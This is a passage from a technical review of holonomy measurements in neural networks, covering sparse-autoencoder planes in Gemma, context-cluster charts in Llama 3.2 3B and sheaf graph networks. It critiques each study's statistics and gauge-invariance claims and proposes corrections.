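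The plan changed once before the experiment, to correct the variance estimate used to choose the sample size. Richards had calculated it from activations before layer 12, but the SAE describes activations after that layer. The corrected estimate used only points reserved for planning. The sample was large enough to detect a 25 percent effect with 90 percent probability.

All comparisons use the natural logarithm of the score, on which a 25 percent increase is 0.223:

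| Comparison | Difference in log score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Active minus mixed, main analysis | −0.294 | −0.440 to −0.149 |
| Active minus mixed, lower magnitude | −0.241 | −0.395 to −0.088 |
| Active minus mixed, higher magnitude | −0.348 | −0.513 to −0.183 |
| Active minus mixed, model with all three plane types | −0.330 | −0.424 to −0.235 |
| Higher minus lower magnitude | −0.094 | −0.227 to 0.039 |
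| Random minus mixed, lower magnitude | 0.190 | 0.040 to 0.340 |
| Random minus mixed, higher magnitude | −0.036 | −0.185 to 0.114 |

The prediction clearly failed. It required an interval entirely above 0.223, the threshold for 25 percent more holonomy, and the interval in the main analysis lies entirely below zero. The size of the reversal is less certain, since this interval runs from 14 to 36 percent less holonomy. It includes −0.223, the equivalent threshold in the other direction, which corresponds to 20 percent less. If the prediction had been materially less holonomy, the result would have been inconclusive by Richards's standard.

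The difference between the two planes also varies widely across base points. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.47, five times the average difference. If the differences are normally distributed, the active-feature plane has the lower score at only about 58 percent of base points.

### What else differs between the planes

The active-feature and mixed planes differ in feature strength as well as meaning. The active-feature plane contains the strongest usable pair of features, so it may have less holonomy because the layer responds more smoothly along directions it uses heavily. The mixed plane contains one active feature, so the control is itself partly meaningful. Richards proposes comparing the strongest pair with another pair of active features, and matching features by strength.

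Another option is to shuffle the meaning and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) did this for a different kind of holonomy, computed from orthogonal maps around cycles in a network of factual relations. In GPT-2 and several other models, the holonomy was far from that of random rotations but indistinguishable from that obtained after randomly reassigning paraphrases within each relation. The maps thus reflected the relations but showed no detectable dependence on particular facts. The test used only 11 cycles and six samples at each node, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

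Another concern is that the loop centers in Gemma are not natural activations. The rescaling moved them by a median of 10.6 loop radii in active-feature planes and 13.9 in mixed planes, with a maximum of 145. Although the loops are small, they may surround points that the model never produces. The centers moved farther in mixed planes, which could have raised those planes' scores.

Richards tested this by regressing the difference in log score on the difference in displacement. Displacement explained only 0.6 percent of the variation, with a slope between −0.002 and 0.016 per loop radius. Even the upper end of that range, multiplied by the 3.3-radius gap between the medians, gives 0.05, about a sixth of the reversal. The average gap may be larger, because some mixed planes moved very far. A nonlinear effect is also possible.

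Richards also wanted to measure how far the centers lie from the distribution of natural activations. The planned measure requires the covariance of the activations, but 390 points are too few to estimate it in 2,304 dimensions. Richards instead used the average distance to the nearest recorded activations, which explained about 0.9 percent of the variation.

The main analysis also adjusted for two other differences, the angle between the directions and how poorly the SAE rebuilds the activations on the loop. These adjustments could not have changed the estimate, which is the regression's intercept. Richards centered the adjusting variables by subtracting their averages, and in a least-squares regression with centered variables the intercept always equals the plain average of the outcome. Richards reports that the estimate barely moved and counts this as evidence against both explanations,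 but the estimate would have remained −0.294 even if one of these variables fully explained the reversal. The same applies to the later adjustment for distance to the nearest activations. Adjusting for a difference between plane types requires using the regression to predict the gap for two planes that do not differ in that variable.

The model with all three plane types does not have this problem, because it includes each plane's angle and rebuilding error separately. It still shows a reversal of −0.330, which is reasonable evidence that those two variables do not explain the result, at least if their effects are roughly linear.

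### Transport distortion

The most serious rival explanation in the paper is that H is not a pure rotation. It also stretches and shears the frame, and this distortion may affect the angle. After the main experiment, Richards recomputed the transport for all 390 pairs of active and mixed planes and tested three measures of distortion:

| Difference between the planes in | Share of variation in the gap explained | Slope distinguishable from zero |
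|---|---|---|
| Total transport residual | 39.5% | Yes |
| Symmetric part of the residual | 14.5% | Not with robust intervals |
| Maximum condition number | 8.2% | Yes |

The 40 percent figure describes variation in the gap from one base point to another. It does not measure how much of the average reversal is explained by distortion, which depends on how much the two plane types differ in distortion on average. Based on the figures above, a difference of one standard deviation in the residual goes with a difference of about 0.92 in log score. If residuals were lower for active-feature planes by about a third of a standard deviation on average, distortion could account for the whole reversal. A regression without centering would show whether the residuals differ by that much.

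The figure may also be partly circular. The paper separates the total residual from its symmetric part, which suggests that the residual is H − I. If so, it includes the rotation itself and would correlate with the score even without distortion. The symmetric part measures distortion better, but it explains less, and its slope can't be distinguished from zero when the calculation allows for uneven scatter in the data.

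Richards suggests that distortion may have contaminated the angle, or that the layer may really treat the two types of plane differently. The choice of coordinates could also explain the difference, because even a pure rotation can look like a rotation combined with a shear in some coordinates.

### A factor from the coordinates

The following check is not from Richards's paper or any other publication. Transport returns coefficients of d₁ and d₂, and the angle is calculated from the antisymmetric part of H, written in these coefficients. This gives the true angle only if d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and equally long at layer 13.

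Suppose that d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular at layer 13, with lengths 2 and 1, so that M = diag(4, 1), and that every vector rotates by a small angle φ. The vector with coefficients (1, 0) has length 2, so its tip moves by 2φ in the direction of d₂. The vector with coefficients (0, 1) has length 1, so its tip moves by φ against the direction of d₁, which is a coefficient of −φ/2 because d₁ has length 2. The off-diagonal entries of H are therefore 2φ and −φ/2. An investigator would take half their difference as the angle and get 1.25φ instead of φ. The entries also average 0.75φ, which looks like shear although the motion is a pure rotation.

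For a general M with entries m₁₁, m₁₂ and m₂₂, a small rotation has the matrix

H = M^(−1/2) R(φ) M^(1/2) ≈ I + (φ / √det M) G,

where R(φ) is an ordinary rotation matrix and G has the rows (−m₁₂, −m₂₂) and (m₁₁, m₁₂). Half the difference between the off-diagonal entries is

φ (m₁₁ + m₂₂) / (2 √det M) = φ · tr M / (2 √det M).

Using the rotation closest to H gives the same result for small angles. The factor equals (s + 1/s)/2, where s is the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch that JD applies to the coefficients. It is 1 if s = 1 and larger otherwise. Dividing by the area does not remove it, so the reported score is |K| times this factor.

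The factor would have to be about 1.34 times as large in mixed planes as in active ones to explain the whole reversal. This would happen if s were typically 2.24 in mixed planes and 1 in active ones, or if equally long directions met at 48 degrees in mixed planes and at right angles in active ones. Richards excluded planes with det M of 0.413 or less, but a difference this large is still possible because the rule allows factors up to 1.56 if both directions have length 1 at layer 13.

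The factor could raise the mixed score if the layer responds strongly to the active direction in a mixed plane and weakly to the inactive one. It could instead raise the active score if two features that are strong in the same text overlap more than a random pair does. Correcting for the factor would weaken the reversal in the first case and strengthen it in the second.

The slope and explained variation of the condition numbers imply that they differ between paired planes by about 0.5 (one standard deviation). The transport residuals differ by only about 0.00008, so these condition numbers can hardly describe the transport matrices and probably describe the frames JD. If so, they measure s, and planes with larger s tended to have higher scores, as the coordinate factor predicts. But the factor would explain only part of this relationship, since its logarithm can rise by at most 0.30 per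 unit of s, while the measured slope is between 0.49 and 1.35. Some of the rest may come from det M in the formula for K, because a plane that the layer almost flattens to a line has a small det M.

Richards's public data should be enough to answer the question. The repository contains the measurements, the list of planes and the analysis scripts, and the model and the SAE are also public. The measurement table may already include M. If not, one can recompute it with two Jacobian-vector products at the start of each of the 1,560 active and mixed loops, 3,120 in total. Subtracting the logarithm of the factor from each log score and repeating the paired comparison would show how much of the reversal remains. The same calculation could compare angles and areas separately. If the two plane types have similar corrected angles but different areas, the reversal would mainly reflect how strongly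 layer 13 stretches each plane.

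## Context clusters and transports in Llama 3.2 3B

Each of Richards's loops surrounds a single point in activation space, whereas the loops in Javidnia's *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) pass through several kinds of text. Sparse autoencoders use the same list of feature directions for prose, web pages and code, which assumes that one dictionary describes a layer in every context. Javidnia questions this assumption because of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. These features overlap and interfere, so the meaning of a direction may depend on the context.

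Javidnia instead uses an atlas, a collection of local coordinate systems called charts, with one chart for each group of similar contexts. If the charts fit together consistently, a feature carried around a loop of charts should return unchanged. In Llama 3.2 3B, the average loop scored 0.554, on a scale where a random rotation scores about 1. However, the product Javidnia computed around each loop depends on the charts' arbitrary axes. Unrelated mismatches between neighboring charts would also produce a score this large after only about four steps.

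### Building the charts

Javidnia ran the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B on Wikipedia articles, web text and source code, and stored about 200,000 token activations from layer 16. Each activation has 3,072 entries. A clustering algorithm sorted them into 128 clusters, which stand for contexts. For each cluster u, principal component analysis (PCA) then found the 32 perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix B_u, the chart gives an activation x the 32 coordinates

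z_u = B_uᵀx

and discards everything else about it. In the language of bundles, the clusters are the points of the base, and the 32-dimensional chart spaces are the fibers.

An edge connects each cluster to the six clusters with the nearest centers, which gives 580 edges. Comparing the charts of two clusters u and v requires activations that both charts describe. Javidnia used the activations whose two nearest cluster centers are those of u and v, and required at least 256 of them, which left 192 usable edges. The main results come from the largest connected part of the remaining graph, which has 90 clusters and 173 edges.

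### Two maps for each edge

Javidnia computes two rotations (possibly with reflections) from chart u to chart v. The first is the transport Q, which comes from the shared activations. Ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients) finds the matrix T that best predicts z_v from z_u, and Q is the orthogonal matrix closest to T.

The second map is computed from the two sets of directions alone, without the shared activations. The matrix B_vᵀB_u contains the inner products between the directions of chart v and those of chart u, and the reference map P is the orthogonal matrix closest to it. Singer and Wu (2011) proved in *Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian* that aligning local PCA bases in this way approximates parallel transport between tangent spaces, under mild conditions on how the data sample a smooth surface.

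The edge defect is g = PᵀQ. It carries a vector from chart u to chart v with Q and back with P, so it is the identity if the two maps agree. Javidnia measures their disagreement with the shearing score

D_shear = ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k),

where k = 32 is the number of directions per chart. The score is 0 if the maps agree and 1 if one is the negative of the other. To get a loop score, Javidnia multiplies the edge defects around a closed path of charts into a matrix h and computes

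D_hol = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k).

The two formulas divide by different numbers, so an edge with a shearing of 0.20 scores 0.28 on the loop scale.

A further measure, jamming, concerns single charts and involves no transport. For this, Javidnia fits a separate dictionary of 256 features to each of 40 clusters and writes each activation as a list z of feature coefficients. The jamming index is

J = k_active / R_eff.

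k_active counts the active features. It is the average of (Σ|z_i|)² / Σz_i², which equals 3 when three entries are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero. R_eff = (tr G)² / tr(G²) similarly counts the directions that matter for the model's next-token prediction. G is the average outer product of the gradients of the prediction loss with respect to the coefficients. A high J means many features are active in a space where few directions affect the prediction.

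### The reported scores

Javidnia repeated the analysis on two other instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same layer number and settings:

| Measurement | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters in the largest connected part | 90 | 78 | 106 |
| Independent loops | 84 | 61 | 80 |
| Mean shearing | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.167 |
| Mean loop defect | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.546 |
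| Correlation of jamming with interference | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.08 |

Interference here means the overlap between pairs of features, weighted by how strongly each pair affects the prediction. The jamming index J tracks interference in Llama but not in the other two models. Even in Llama, the correlation ranges from 0.07 to 0.81 across layers, so J is not a reliable measure of interference.

Some edges are ill-conditioned: the regression matrix T nearly flattens some direction, so the closest rotation is sensitive to noise. As Javidnia removed more of these edges, the mean loop defect in Llama fell from 0.554 to 0.456, and the number of independent loops fell from 84 to 17. Poor conditioning may therefore inflate the loop defects, but the two averages cover different sets of loops, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

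The results are reproducible once the activations and clusters are fixed. Five random seeds for the later steps gave mean loop defects between 0.545 and 0.558, and raising or lowering the regression penalty tenfold made almost no difference. But sampling noise raises some of the lower shearing scores. On one edge, the score fell from 0.074 with 256 resampled activations to 0.040 with 2,736.

In a control experiment, Javidnia kept the activations, clusters and edges but replaced the PCA directions in every chart with random ones. The median shearing rose from 0.206 to 0.644 and the mean loop defect from 0.554 to 1.002. Javidnia concludes that the scores depend on learned local geometry. The control shows that the PCA directions of neighboring clusters are related, since two random sets of 32 directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular. But PCA directions from clusters cut from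 a single flat cloud of points would also score lower than random ones if the cloud varied more in some directions than in others, so the control cannot distinguish a curved arrangement of charts from a flat one.

### Theorems that no model could violate

One of Javidnia's main results is a spanning-tree theorem. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the clusters without forming a loop. Starting from one cluster, we can choose the axes of every other chart so that each edge matrix in the tree becomes the identity. Each edge outside the tree closes one loop with it, and in the new axes that edge's matrix equals the product of the matrices around the loop. The triangle of matrices is the simplest case. In Llama, the tree contains 89 of the 173 edges, and the remaining 84 each close one loop.

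This is a standard fact of gauge theory. It holds for any invertible matrices on the edges of any connected graph, as long as the matrix for crossing an edge backward is the inverse of the one for crossing it forward. Salahshour (2026), in *What a collective can hold in common*, states it for groups of animals that each represent the world in their own coordinates.

Javidnia checked the theorem numerically. The tree edges differed from the identity by about 0.00002, and the remaining edges matched their loop products to within about a millionth. Because the theorem is an algebraic identity, a larger deviation would only have revealed a programming error. Even in the random-bases control, the tree edges matched the identity just as closely. Javidnia nevertheless takes this agreement as support for the claim that the loop defect is not an artifact of the coordinates.

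The paper also proves the other two inequalities, so they hold in any model, and the evidence about Llama comes from the sizes of the scores. In the first, for any matrices Q and P and any data z_u, the average squared difference between Qz_u and Pz_u is at least ‖Q − P‖² times the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of z_u. This bound can be very loose. The left side was typically about eight times the right side in Llama, and more than five million times the right side on one edge in Qwen. The second inequality gives a lower limit on interference within a chart. Javidnia found no violations, as expected, but the limit was positive in 35 of the 40 clusters tested in Llama, which is informative because the theorem does not guarantee it.

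### Three checks on the loop defects

The following three calculations are not from Javidnia's paper or any other publication. They use only its formulas and reported numbers.

**The score of a random rotation.** For any orthogonal h, ‖h − I‖² = 2k − 2 tr h, so

D_hol² = 1 − tr(h)/k.

The trace of a random orthogonal matrix has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so with k = 32, a random h has a D_hol of 1, give or take about 0.016. Javidnia gives the range of D_hol as 0 to 1, but h = −I gives √2, and one loop in the random-bases control gave 1.045. The control's mean of 1.002 matches what completely random loop products would give.

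If h turned every direction by the same angle, the formula would give 46 degrees for a loop defect of 0.554 and 23 degrees per edge for a shearing of 0.202. These angles are much larger than the rotations of millionths of a radian reported for image classifiers, and far too large to be rounding errors.

The paper gives the largest shearing on any edge in Llama as 0.374, but in a separate test of stability under resampling, the edge between clusters 3 and 33 scores about 0.70. Javidnia does not explain the difference. Two unrelated rotations have a shearing of about 0.71, so the higher figure would mean that the edge's two maps have almost nothing in common.

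**The effect of loop length.** Suppose that the edge defects around a loop are unrelated, so that each one turns vectors in directions that have nothing to do with the others. Averaging a matrix g over all possible orientations of its axes leaves only (tr(g)/k) I. The expected value of tr(h)/k for the loop is therefore the product of the edge values of tr(g)/k, and each edge contributes 1 − 2D_shear². For a loop of L edges with equal shearing, this gives approximately

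D_hol² = 1 − (1 − 2D_shear²)^L.

At the mean shearing of 0.2015, loops of three, four and five edges would have defects of 0.47, 0.54 and 0.59. The observed mean defect of 0.554 corresponds to 4.3 edges. Four unrelated turns of 23 degrees add up like steps of a random walk, to about √4 × 23 = 46 degrees.

Javidnia does not report how many edges the loops contain. That number depends on the spanning tree, because a different tree selects a different set of loops. If the loops typically have four or five edges, their defects provide no evidence of any pattern beyond the mismatch on single edges. If the loops are much longer, the defects would have to partly cancel.

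The formula can be compared with Javidnia's measurements at other layers of Llama. Setting L = 4 for every layer gives:

| Layer | Median shearing | Loop defect predicted for four edges | Measured mean loop defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.214 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.162 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.206 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.208 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.225 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

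Javidnia reports that the loop defect falls toward layer 12 and then rises again, and that shearing follows a similar course. These appear to be mostly one finding, since the shearing scores and a single loop length of four reproduce five of the six loop defects in the table to within 0.02. But that length was chosen to fit, so testing the explanation still requires the actual loop lengths.

Loop length could also explain some of the differences between models. Gemma has less shearing than Llama but almost the same loop defect. Unrelated edge defects would produce this result if Gemma's loops had about six edges, which is plausible because its graph is larger and has slightly fewer independent loops.

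With 16 directions per chart, increasing the number of clusters from 64 to 256 lowered the median shearing from 0.245 to 0.186, while the mean loop defect barely changed, from 0.576 to 0.566. Javidnia considers this a sign of robustness. But the coarser graph had 85 independent loops among 55 clusters and the finer one only 23 among 99, so the finer graph's loops were probably longer, which would offset the lower shearing.

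Javidnia states that ‖h − I‖ is gauge-invariant, meaning that it doesn't depend on the choice of axes in the charts. This would follow if the edge defects obeyed the two-ended gauge law of transport matrices, which Salahshour requires the maps between animals to obey.

The maps Q and P do follow this law. If we rotate the axes of each chart, replacing B_u with B_uR_u, then Q becomes R_vᵀQR_u and P becomes R_vᵀPR_u. But in the edge defect, the factors from chart v cancel:

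PᵀQ becomes (R_uᵀPᵀR_v)(R_vᵀQR_u) = R_uᵀ(PᵀQ)R_u.

So g changes only with the axes of its starting chart, because it carries a vector from u to v and back, and is therefore a map from chart u to itself. The next defect on the loop maps chart v to itself, in v's axes. Multiplying the two treats the coordinates of one chart as if they belonged to the other. The change-of-axes factors from different charts do not cancel in general, so the loop product changes with the axes.

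For example, if three charts have two directions each and every edge defect is a 10-degree rotation in the same sense, the product of the defects is a 30-degree rotation, with a loop defect of 0.37. Reversing the sign of one axis in the second chart reverses the rotation that starts there and leaves the other two unchanged, so the product becomes a 10-degree rotation, with a loop defect of 0.12. PCA does not determine the signs of its directions, so a different software library could produce this change from the same data.

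The stability tests do not rule this out. Javidnia resampled the shared activations but kept the chart directions fixed. The runs with five seeds did repeat the PCA, but an average over 84 loops can stay the same while individual loops change. Inconsistent axes may even explain why unrelated edge defects predict the loop scores so well, because writing each defect in the axes of a different chart makes the defects look less related, even if the underlying rotations have much in common.

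The spanning-tree theorem requires the defect for the reverse edge to be the inverse of g, which is QᵀP. Applying the definition in the reverse direction does not generally give this. Even if Q and P for the reverse edge are the exact inverses of those for the forward edge, the result is PQᵀ. The near-zero errors on the tree edges imply that the program inverts g instead of computing the reverse defect. The loop product then also depends on which end of each edge the program treats as the start.

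Repairing the calculation requires no new measurements. Multiplying the transports Q around a loop gives a proper holonomy H_Q, and multiplying the reference maps gives another, H_P. Carrying each edge defect back to the starting chart with P before multiplying the defects gives H_P⁻¹H_Q, which measures how far the two holonomies disagree. This requires the reverse transports to be the inverses of the forward ones. Javidnia's code is public, so others could recompute the scores this way.

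There seems to be no published correction or reply. The second version of the paper, which Javidnia posted on 14 March 2026, still contains the product of edge defects. Salahshour cites the paper in September but uses maps that follow the two-ended law. Richards claims the first holonomy measurement inside a transformer language model "to our knowledge", and this may be right if the published loop product is not a holonomy.

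### Different subspaces of one flat space

If the repaired loop scores are also large, that would show that 32-dimensional descriptions of different contexts do not combine into one consistent set of 32 coordinates, so the result of translating a description from one context to another would depend on the route. It would not show that Llama's activation space is curved, because all layer 16 activations lie in the same flat space. A shared activation is the same vector whichever chart describes it, but the charts discard different parts of that vector.

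The edge defects come entirely from this discarded part. Write an activation as x = B_uz_u + r, where r is the part that chart u discards. Its coordinates in chart v are then

z_v = B_vᵀB_uz_u + B_vᵀr.

If z_u does not help predict r, the regression returns B_vᵀB_u, apart from the small effect of the penalty. Q and P are then the same, and the edge has no defect. If the charts kept all 3,072 directions, r would be zero, and every edge defect would also be zero given enough activations to fit the regression.

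A defect arises when the coordinates a chart keeps predict part of what it discards. Suppose activations have three entries. Chart u keeps the first two, while chart v keeps the first entry and a direction tilted by 60 degrees from the second axis toward the third. The two sets of directions give P = I. Suppose also that, among the shared activations, the third entry is on average half the first, and the second entry doesn't help predict it. In the regression, the first coordinate of chart u then also contributes to the second coordinate of chart v. The closest rotation is by arctan(0.5 × tan 30°), or about 16 degrees, and the shearing is 0.14, even though the space is flat and each activation has the same three entries throughout.

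In Llama, such correlations could have at least two sources. First, PCA makes the kept coordinates uncorrelated with the discarded part over a whole cluster, but the two may still be correlated over the activations near its boundary, which are the ones Javidnia uses. Second, the printed formulas do not subtract the mean from the shared activations. If this mean is far from zero, the regression must fit it as well as the variation around it, and part of the mean may lie in directions the chart discards. Repeating the regression with centered activations would show how much this matters.

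Another simple test is to keep more directions per chart. When Javidnia doubled the number from 16 to 32, the mean loop defect fell at all three cluster counts, but only by 0.007 to 0.029. Keeping even more directions would show whether the defect continues to fall, but edges with only a few hundred shared activations have too few to fit a regression in many more dimensions.

A better control than random directions would be artificial data with different local subspaces in one flat space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) models activations this way, dividing activation space into regions that each have their own center and their own few directions of variation, plus independent noise. One could fit such a model to layer 16 of Llama, draw 200,000 artificial activations from it and run Javidnia's method on them. The argument above shows that different subspaces can produce edge defects without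 curvature, but a test like this is needed to show whether they produce defects as large as those in Llama. If the artificial data had similar scores, no further explanation would be needed.

A single dictionary of features could also produce different subspaces in different contexts. It can contain thousands of directions in the full activation space, some active mainly in code and others mainly in prose, so PCA would find different subspaces in the two contexts even if no feature changed its direction or meaning. Even sound loop scores would therefore not refute the assumption Javidnia set out to test. Following individual features from one context to another is a more direct test. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, where 22 sparse-autoencoder features recurred in all four settings used to find them. In interventions on one feature at a time,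 only one feature per model improved translation quality across the large majority of 23 language configurations. The features' directions were fixed, but most of their effects on the output did not carry over reliably from one setting to another.

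## Graph networks with transport built in

Javidnia estimated transports between contexts after Llama 3.2 3B had finished training, and the model never applies them. Other networks do apply a transport rule, because they have a connection built into the forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into an output. Researchers can replace that connection in a trained network and check whether the predictions change. Grover and Bourgerie (2026) did this in *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?* with networks trained to count triangles in graphs. Replacing the learned transports made the predictions much worse. However, networks trained without any transports performed about as well as those with their learned transports intact, and the experiments could not isolate holonomy as the cause of the worse predictions.

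### Convolution on a curved surface

An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum of the nearby features at each position. On a sphere, two things go wrong. No direction is preferred, so it is unclear how to align the kernel, and the features to be added lie in different fibers. Weiler and colleagues choose axes arbitrarily at every point and restrict the kernel so that the choice does not matter. Their convolution computes the new feature at a point p as follows:

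1. For each position v in the kernel's window, follow the straightest path from p in the direction v, for the length of v, to a point q.
2. Parallel-transport the feature at q back to p along this path.
3. Multiply the result by the kernel matrix K(v), and add up the products for all v.

Rotating the axes at p by g changes the coordinates of v to gv and multiplies a feature by some matrix ρ(g). For a temperature, which is a single number, ρ(g) is 1. For a wind vector it is g itself. The output changes in the right way for every g if

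K(gv) = ρ_out(g) K(v) ρ_in(g)⁻¹.

This condition is called gauge equivariance. If the input and output are both temperatures, the condition becomes K(gv) = K(v), so the weights can depend only on distance. If the output is instead a wind vector, the kernel K(v) = v is allowed, and the sum points toward the warmer side.

The set of allowed g depends on the surface. A Möbius strip has no consistent choice of left and right, so kernels on it must also satisfy the condition for reflections. Weiler and colleagues built a network with such kernels, and it outperformed one without this constraint.

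In these networks, the shape of the surface determines the transport. Even before training, a feature that passes through several layers can reach the same point by two routes with a different orientation each time. Holonomy measured here would therefore describe the surface, not what the network learned.

### Stalks and learned edge maps

A graph network keeps a vector x_v at each node v of a graph and updates it using the vectors of neighboring nodes. The simplest designs add up the neighbors' vectors unchanged, which is the flat rule. A sheaf neural network instead gives each node and each edge its own vector space, called a stalk. Each edge between nodes u and v has two learned matrices, F_u and F_v, which map the stalks of u and v to the stalk of the edge. The vectors at the two nodes agree if F_v x_v = F_u x_u.

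Each layer reduces the disagreement, in the simplest case by subtracting a multiple of F_vᵀ(F_v x_v − F_u x_u) from x_v for every neighbor u. If the maps are rotations, F_vᵀF_v is the identity, and this expression becomes x_v − T x_u, where

T = F_vᵀF_u

is the transport from u to v. It takes a vector into the edge with F_u and out at the other end with F_vᵀ. In the usual learned version, the network computes each F from the features at both ends of the edge, so the connection changes with the input. *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026) notes that theory guarantees that a network can learn any sheaf on a graph, but does not describe which ones training reaches.

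Take a triangle with nodes a, b and c, and let R(α) be the rotation of the plane by α. On the edge between a and b, let F_a = R(50°) and F_b = R(10°), so the transport from a to b is R(−10°)R(50°) = R(40°). Let the other edges give R(30°) from b to c and R(−50°) from c back to a. The holonomy is then

H = R(−50°) R(30°) R(40°) = R(20°).

Three rounds of message passing can make this rotation matter. A vector x that leaves a and returns by both directions around the triangle contributes

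(R(20°) + R(−20°)) x = 2 cos(20°) x ≈ 1.88x,

compared with 2x if the connection is flat. Grover and Bourgerie prove this for any angle. They also prove that holonomy has a cost. Unlimited diffusion preserves only signals that every loop returns unchanged, and a rotation by 20 degrees returns only the zero vector unchanged. Over three layers the cost is small here, since with a step size of 1 the most persistent signal loses about 2 percent of its length.

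The formula gives little reason to expect that a network needs holonomy to count triangles. A standard way to count them is to add up the signals that return after three steps. Identity transports give each triangle its full weight of 2, and a twist by θ lowers that to 2 cos θ. However, a real network receives the returning signal mixed with signals from other nodes and applies nonlinear functions to it, so the formula doesn't determine what a network learns in training.

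### Measuring and replacing the connection

Ordinary graph networks cannot in general count triangles, which are the shortest loops that can have holonomy. Grover and Bourgerie therefore used triangle counting to test Neural Sheaf Diffusion, a standard sheaf network. Their version has two-dimensional stalks and three layers that share one learned connection, so a message can travel around a triangle under one set of transports.

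They trained ten networks at each of five training-set sizes, from 30 to 3,000 artificial graphs, and generated a separate training set for each network. Each graph has 100 to 160 nodes, grouped into communities whose members mostly connect to each other. The networks predict the logarithm of one plus the number of triangles, rescaled to have variance 1 in the training set. Always guessing the training average therefore gives a mean squared error of about 1.

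To measure holonomy, they read the transports directly from the network, multiplied them around every triangle in the test graphs, and computed the angle

twist(H) = arccos(tr(H)/2).

The transports are the matrices the network uses, so no alignment procedure can distort this measurement. The average twist rose from 0.020 radians after training on 30 graphs to 0.780 radians, about 45 degrees, after training on 3,000. The numerical checks showed errors of at most 0.0000003, which is too small to account for these rotations.

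Grover and Bourgerie also tested networks with diagonal or unrestricted edge maps. They make strict claims about holonomy only for the SO(2) models, whose transports are rotations of the plane. They use only the term "loop products" for the diagonal and unrestricted networks, because those maps may stretch vectors or have no inverse.

They then replaced the connection in the trained SO(2) networks in three ways, leaving all other weights unchanged:

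- Synchronized Flat assigns an angle φ_u to each node, choosing the angles so that their differences approximate the learned rotations. The new transport from v to u is R(φ_u − φ_v), and these differences cancel around every loop.
- Shuffled keeps the learned rotations but assigns them to randomly chosen edges.
- Identity removes all rotations.

The table shows the average increase in squared error on 200 test graphs:

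| Training graphs | Synchronized Flat | Shuffled | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.158 |
| 300 | 0.402 | 0.228 | 1.195 |
| 1,000 | 1.532 | 1.668 | 1.956 |
| 3,000 | 1.276 | 1.282 | 1.512 |

With 1,000 or 3,000 training graphs, every replacement made every network worse. The corrected p-value is 0.029 in all six comparisons, the lowest possible with ten networks and 15 tests. The damage varies greatly. For Synchronized Flat at 3,000 graphs, its standard deviation, 1.79, is larger than its average. The intact networks had an error of about 0.58 at that size, so the average network with a replaced connection did worse than guessing.

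These networks rely on which rotation belongs to which edge. But Synchronized Flat changes the individual rotations as well as the loop products, and the remaining weights had adapted to the old rotations. Twist also did not predict the damage under Synchronized Flat, since its correlation with the increase in error was −0.19 (p = 0.19) among networks trained on the same number of graphs. Under Identity, error did increase more in networks that lost more twist (correlation 0.46), but Identity also removes the rotation on every edge.

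Grover and Bourgerie did not run a control that could separate the two effects. The control would draw a random angle ψ_u for each node u and replace the transport T from v to u with R(ψ_u) T R(−ψ_v), which changes the edge rotations but preserves every loop product. If this did as much damage as a flattening that changed the edge rotations by the same amount, the networks would depend on familiar coordinates and not on holonomy.

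### Networks that never had the transports

Replacing a connection after training shows what one trained network relies on. Whether the task calls for learned transports is a separate question, and answering it requires training other networks without them. Grover and Bourgerie trained networks with identity transports from the start, and also repeated the comparison on random graphs in which each of the 100 nodes has exactly six neighbors. The errors below are for 3,000 training graphs:

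| Model | Community graphs | Six-neighbor graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, new connection in each layer | 0.576 | 1.035 |
| Learned, one connection for all layers | 0.583 | 1.035 |
| Identity transports | 0.636 | 1.034 |
| Always guessing the training average | 0.969 | 1.026 |

On the community graphs, the learned connection does slightly better, but by a margin only about as large as its standard error. The paper's claim that identity-trained networks can outperform learned ones comes from smaller test sets of eight graphs per network, on which the identity networks had an error of 0.179. The paper does not explain why this is so far below 0.636. Both comparisons suggest that learned transports are unnecessary here, but neither shows that they do harm.

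The task is a weak test of triangle counting. After 30 training graphs, a linear regression that received only the number of nodes and edges and five summaries of the nodes' degrees (their numbers of neighbors) had an error of 0.053, compared with 0.203 for a network that received a list of all the triangles. Degrees therefore almost determine the triangle count in these graphs. In the graphs where every node has six neighbors, degrees carry no information about the count, and the sheaf networks did no better than guessing. Grover and Bourgerie were looking for the mechanism their networks use to count triangles, but the networks may not have learned to count them.

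Even so, training on the six-neighbor graphs produced twist, averaging 0.255 radians with 300 training graphs. Twist grew more in networks trained to identify a node's community than in those trained to count triangles. The community task does not require loops, so holonomy can evidently arise as a by-product of training.

The paper therefore gives only a limited answer to its title question. A trained network's predictions can depend on its learned connection even when rotations are "neither necessary nor demonstrably beneficial", and the interventions do not establish that holonomy specifically is the counting mechanism. These findings come from three-layer networks counting triangles in artificial graphs.

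### Reliance on real graphs

Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, found the same split on real benchmark graphs. On Minesweeper, replacing a trained network's edge maps with the identity lowered its AUROC by 0.371, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a network trained with one pair of maps shared by all edges in each layer did better than the original.

If a linear classifier computes wᵀTx, replacing T with the identity can ruin its output, but a classifier trained without T can learn the weights Tᵀw and compute the same function. This works when T is the same everywhere, but one set of weights cannot always replace different maps on different edges.

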